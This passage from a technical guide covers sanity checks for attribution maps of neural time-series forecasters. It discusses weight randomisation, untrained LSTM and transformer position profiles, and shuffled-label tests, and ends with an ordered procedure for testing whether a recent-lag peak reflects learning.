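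The probe is also a different network from the one under study. Training with gaps penalises dependence on any single event, so the probe may rely less on the last event than the original does. At 5% masking the difference is probably small, but it would grow with the masking rate.

### What an untrained network's profile looks like

Deletion tests compare a map with the trained forecaster's behaviour. Another test is whether the map depends on training at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in only one layer at a time, and compared the new maps with the original. A map that hardly changes can't be describing what the network has learned.

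For recency, the useful comparison is between the time profiles of trained and untrained networks. If the average profile of several untrained networks has the same recent peak as the trained network's profile, learning is not needed to explain the peak, which could come from the architecture or the attribution method.

Some architectures should produce attributions that peak at recent lags even before training. *Scalable Online Recurrent Learning Using Columnar Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the forget gates of untrained LSTMs are near 0.5 under common initialisations, and that a stored value fades almost to zero within five steps. The gradient along the cell state also halves at each step. A saliency profile with that decay puts 50% of its mass on lag 1 and 97% on lags 1 to 5.

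Causal transformers have a different starting profile. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives it for networks with random weights. An untrained attention layer has no reason to prefer any position, so it averages everything up to the current one. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, also carries each position's own content forward. With a share $\alpha$ for the average, each layer applies

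$$N = (1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha M, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{1}{i} \ \text{ for } j \le i$$

where $I$ keeps each position as it is and $M$ does the averaging. The last row of $N^H$ gives the influence of every position on the last one after $H$ layers. For four patches, two layers and $\alpha = 0.5$, the shares from oldest to newest are 26%, 19%, 16% and 39%. The newest patch leads because the residual connections pass it straight through, and the oldest comes second because it enters the most averages.

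Chowdhury measured gradients in a randomly initialised language model with 24 layers and found that their ranking over positions had a correlation of 0.99 with the formula's. The ratio between the highest and lowest influence was about 100 before training and 1,000 afterwards. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces broad, often U-shaped profiles to causal masking, residual connections and positional encoding. Both papers concern language models, but the derivation should also apply to decoder-only forecasters that predict from the last position. It doesn't apply to encoders without a causal mask.

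A recent peak that survives random weights can still be accurate. In an untrained LSTM, the influence of an input fades within a few steps, so a faithful map of the network has a recent peak. To check whether the architecture or the attribution method produced the peak, the analyst can change the untrained network's latest inputs by realistic amounts, then make the same changes to earlier inputs and compare the effects on the output. If changing the latest inputs doesn't have a larger effect, the method created the peak.

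### Weight randomisation on time series

Two studies applied the check to time-series classifiers. *Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) measured the rank correlation between a convolutional network's original maps and those from partly randomised versions of it. Randomising a single layer made most maps unrelated to the originals. The exception was guided backpropagation, a variant of saliency that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed close to the originals when only the upper layers were random.

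Löffler and colleagues randomised convolutional networks from the output layer downwards to check whether the attribution maps changed. Saliency, integrated gradients and two methods based on changing the inputs consistently passed, while guided backpropagation and two other methods often gave similar maps for random and trained networks. They left LSTMs out of the classification tests, partly because of vanishing saliency in preliminary runs, so the check is missing for the networks where it would be most informative about recency. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that methods based on removing inputs reliably pass on tabular data and images.

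None of these results settles the question for a time profile, because two sets of maps can be uncorrelated and still have the same profile. Suppose a random network's attributions have the same magnitude at each lag as the trained network's, but independent random signs. The correlation between the signed maps is zero on average, so the method passes the randomisation test. But the averaged magnitudes are identical, so the random network's profile has the same recent peak as the trained network's.

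*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) notes that the original randomisation tests used unsigned attributions, which may have skewed the results for methods whose signs carry meaning. It also argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model's weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative.

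Mercier and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, and the correlation with the original maps fell to between 0.05 and 0.2. To run a similar test on a forecaster, the analyst pairs each training window with the future of a different window. A large network can memorise these pairs, but recent values in them are no more informative about the future than older ones. If the network's attribution profile still peaks at recent values, the cause may be the architecture, the training procedure or the attribution method. A test that only randomises the weights cannot reveal an effect of the training procedure.

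### An ordered procedure

The checks work best in a fixed order, because a later result is hard to interpret without the earlier ones.

1. Check the accuracy. Compare the forecaster, horizon by horizon, with a rule that repeats the last value, a seasonal-naive rule and a similar network trained on only the last few values. If it does no better than repeating the last value, a recent peak may accurately show a network that has learned little else. If it clearly beats the network with the short window, it is probably using older inputs, and a map that gives them nothing is suspect.

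2. Truncate the history, or retrain with a shorter window if the model needs a fixed length. Record the change in the forecasts as well as the error. If neither changes much, the forecaster hardly uses the old values and the recent peak is credible. If the forecasts move but the error stays the same, the forecaster uses old values that it could do without. A large rise in error means that the old values matter, possibly through many small contributions or by identifying the process, even if the map shows almost nothing there.

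3. Vary the baseline. Recompute the profile with the training mean, the window mean and random draws from the data, and compare it with saliency, which needs no baseline. A peak that moves or vanishes owes its position at least partly to the method. One that stays put under all of them does not come from the choice of baseline, although another feature of the method could still cause it.

4. Randomise the weights. Average the profiles of several untrained networks with the same architecture and initialisation. If the peak disappears, training produced it, though it may still be over-reliance. If it remains at the same height, the architecture or the method is enough to explain it, and realistic changes to the latest inputs can show which. If the trained network's peak is much higher than the untrained one's, only the difference needs an explanation from training.

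5. Compare the map with the latest-first order in a deletion test, using at least two kinds of replacement. If the map wins under both, it identifies influential inputs that a simple preference for recent values would miss. If it wins only under mean masking, the result may depend on unrealistic jumps. A tie means that the map adds nothing measurable to the statement that recent inputs matter, and a map that loses is a worse guide to the forecaster than a rule that ignores it.
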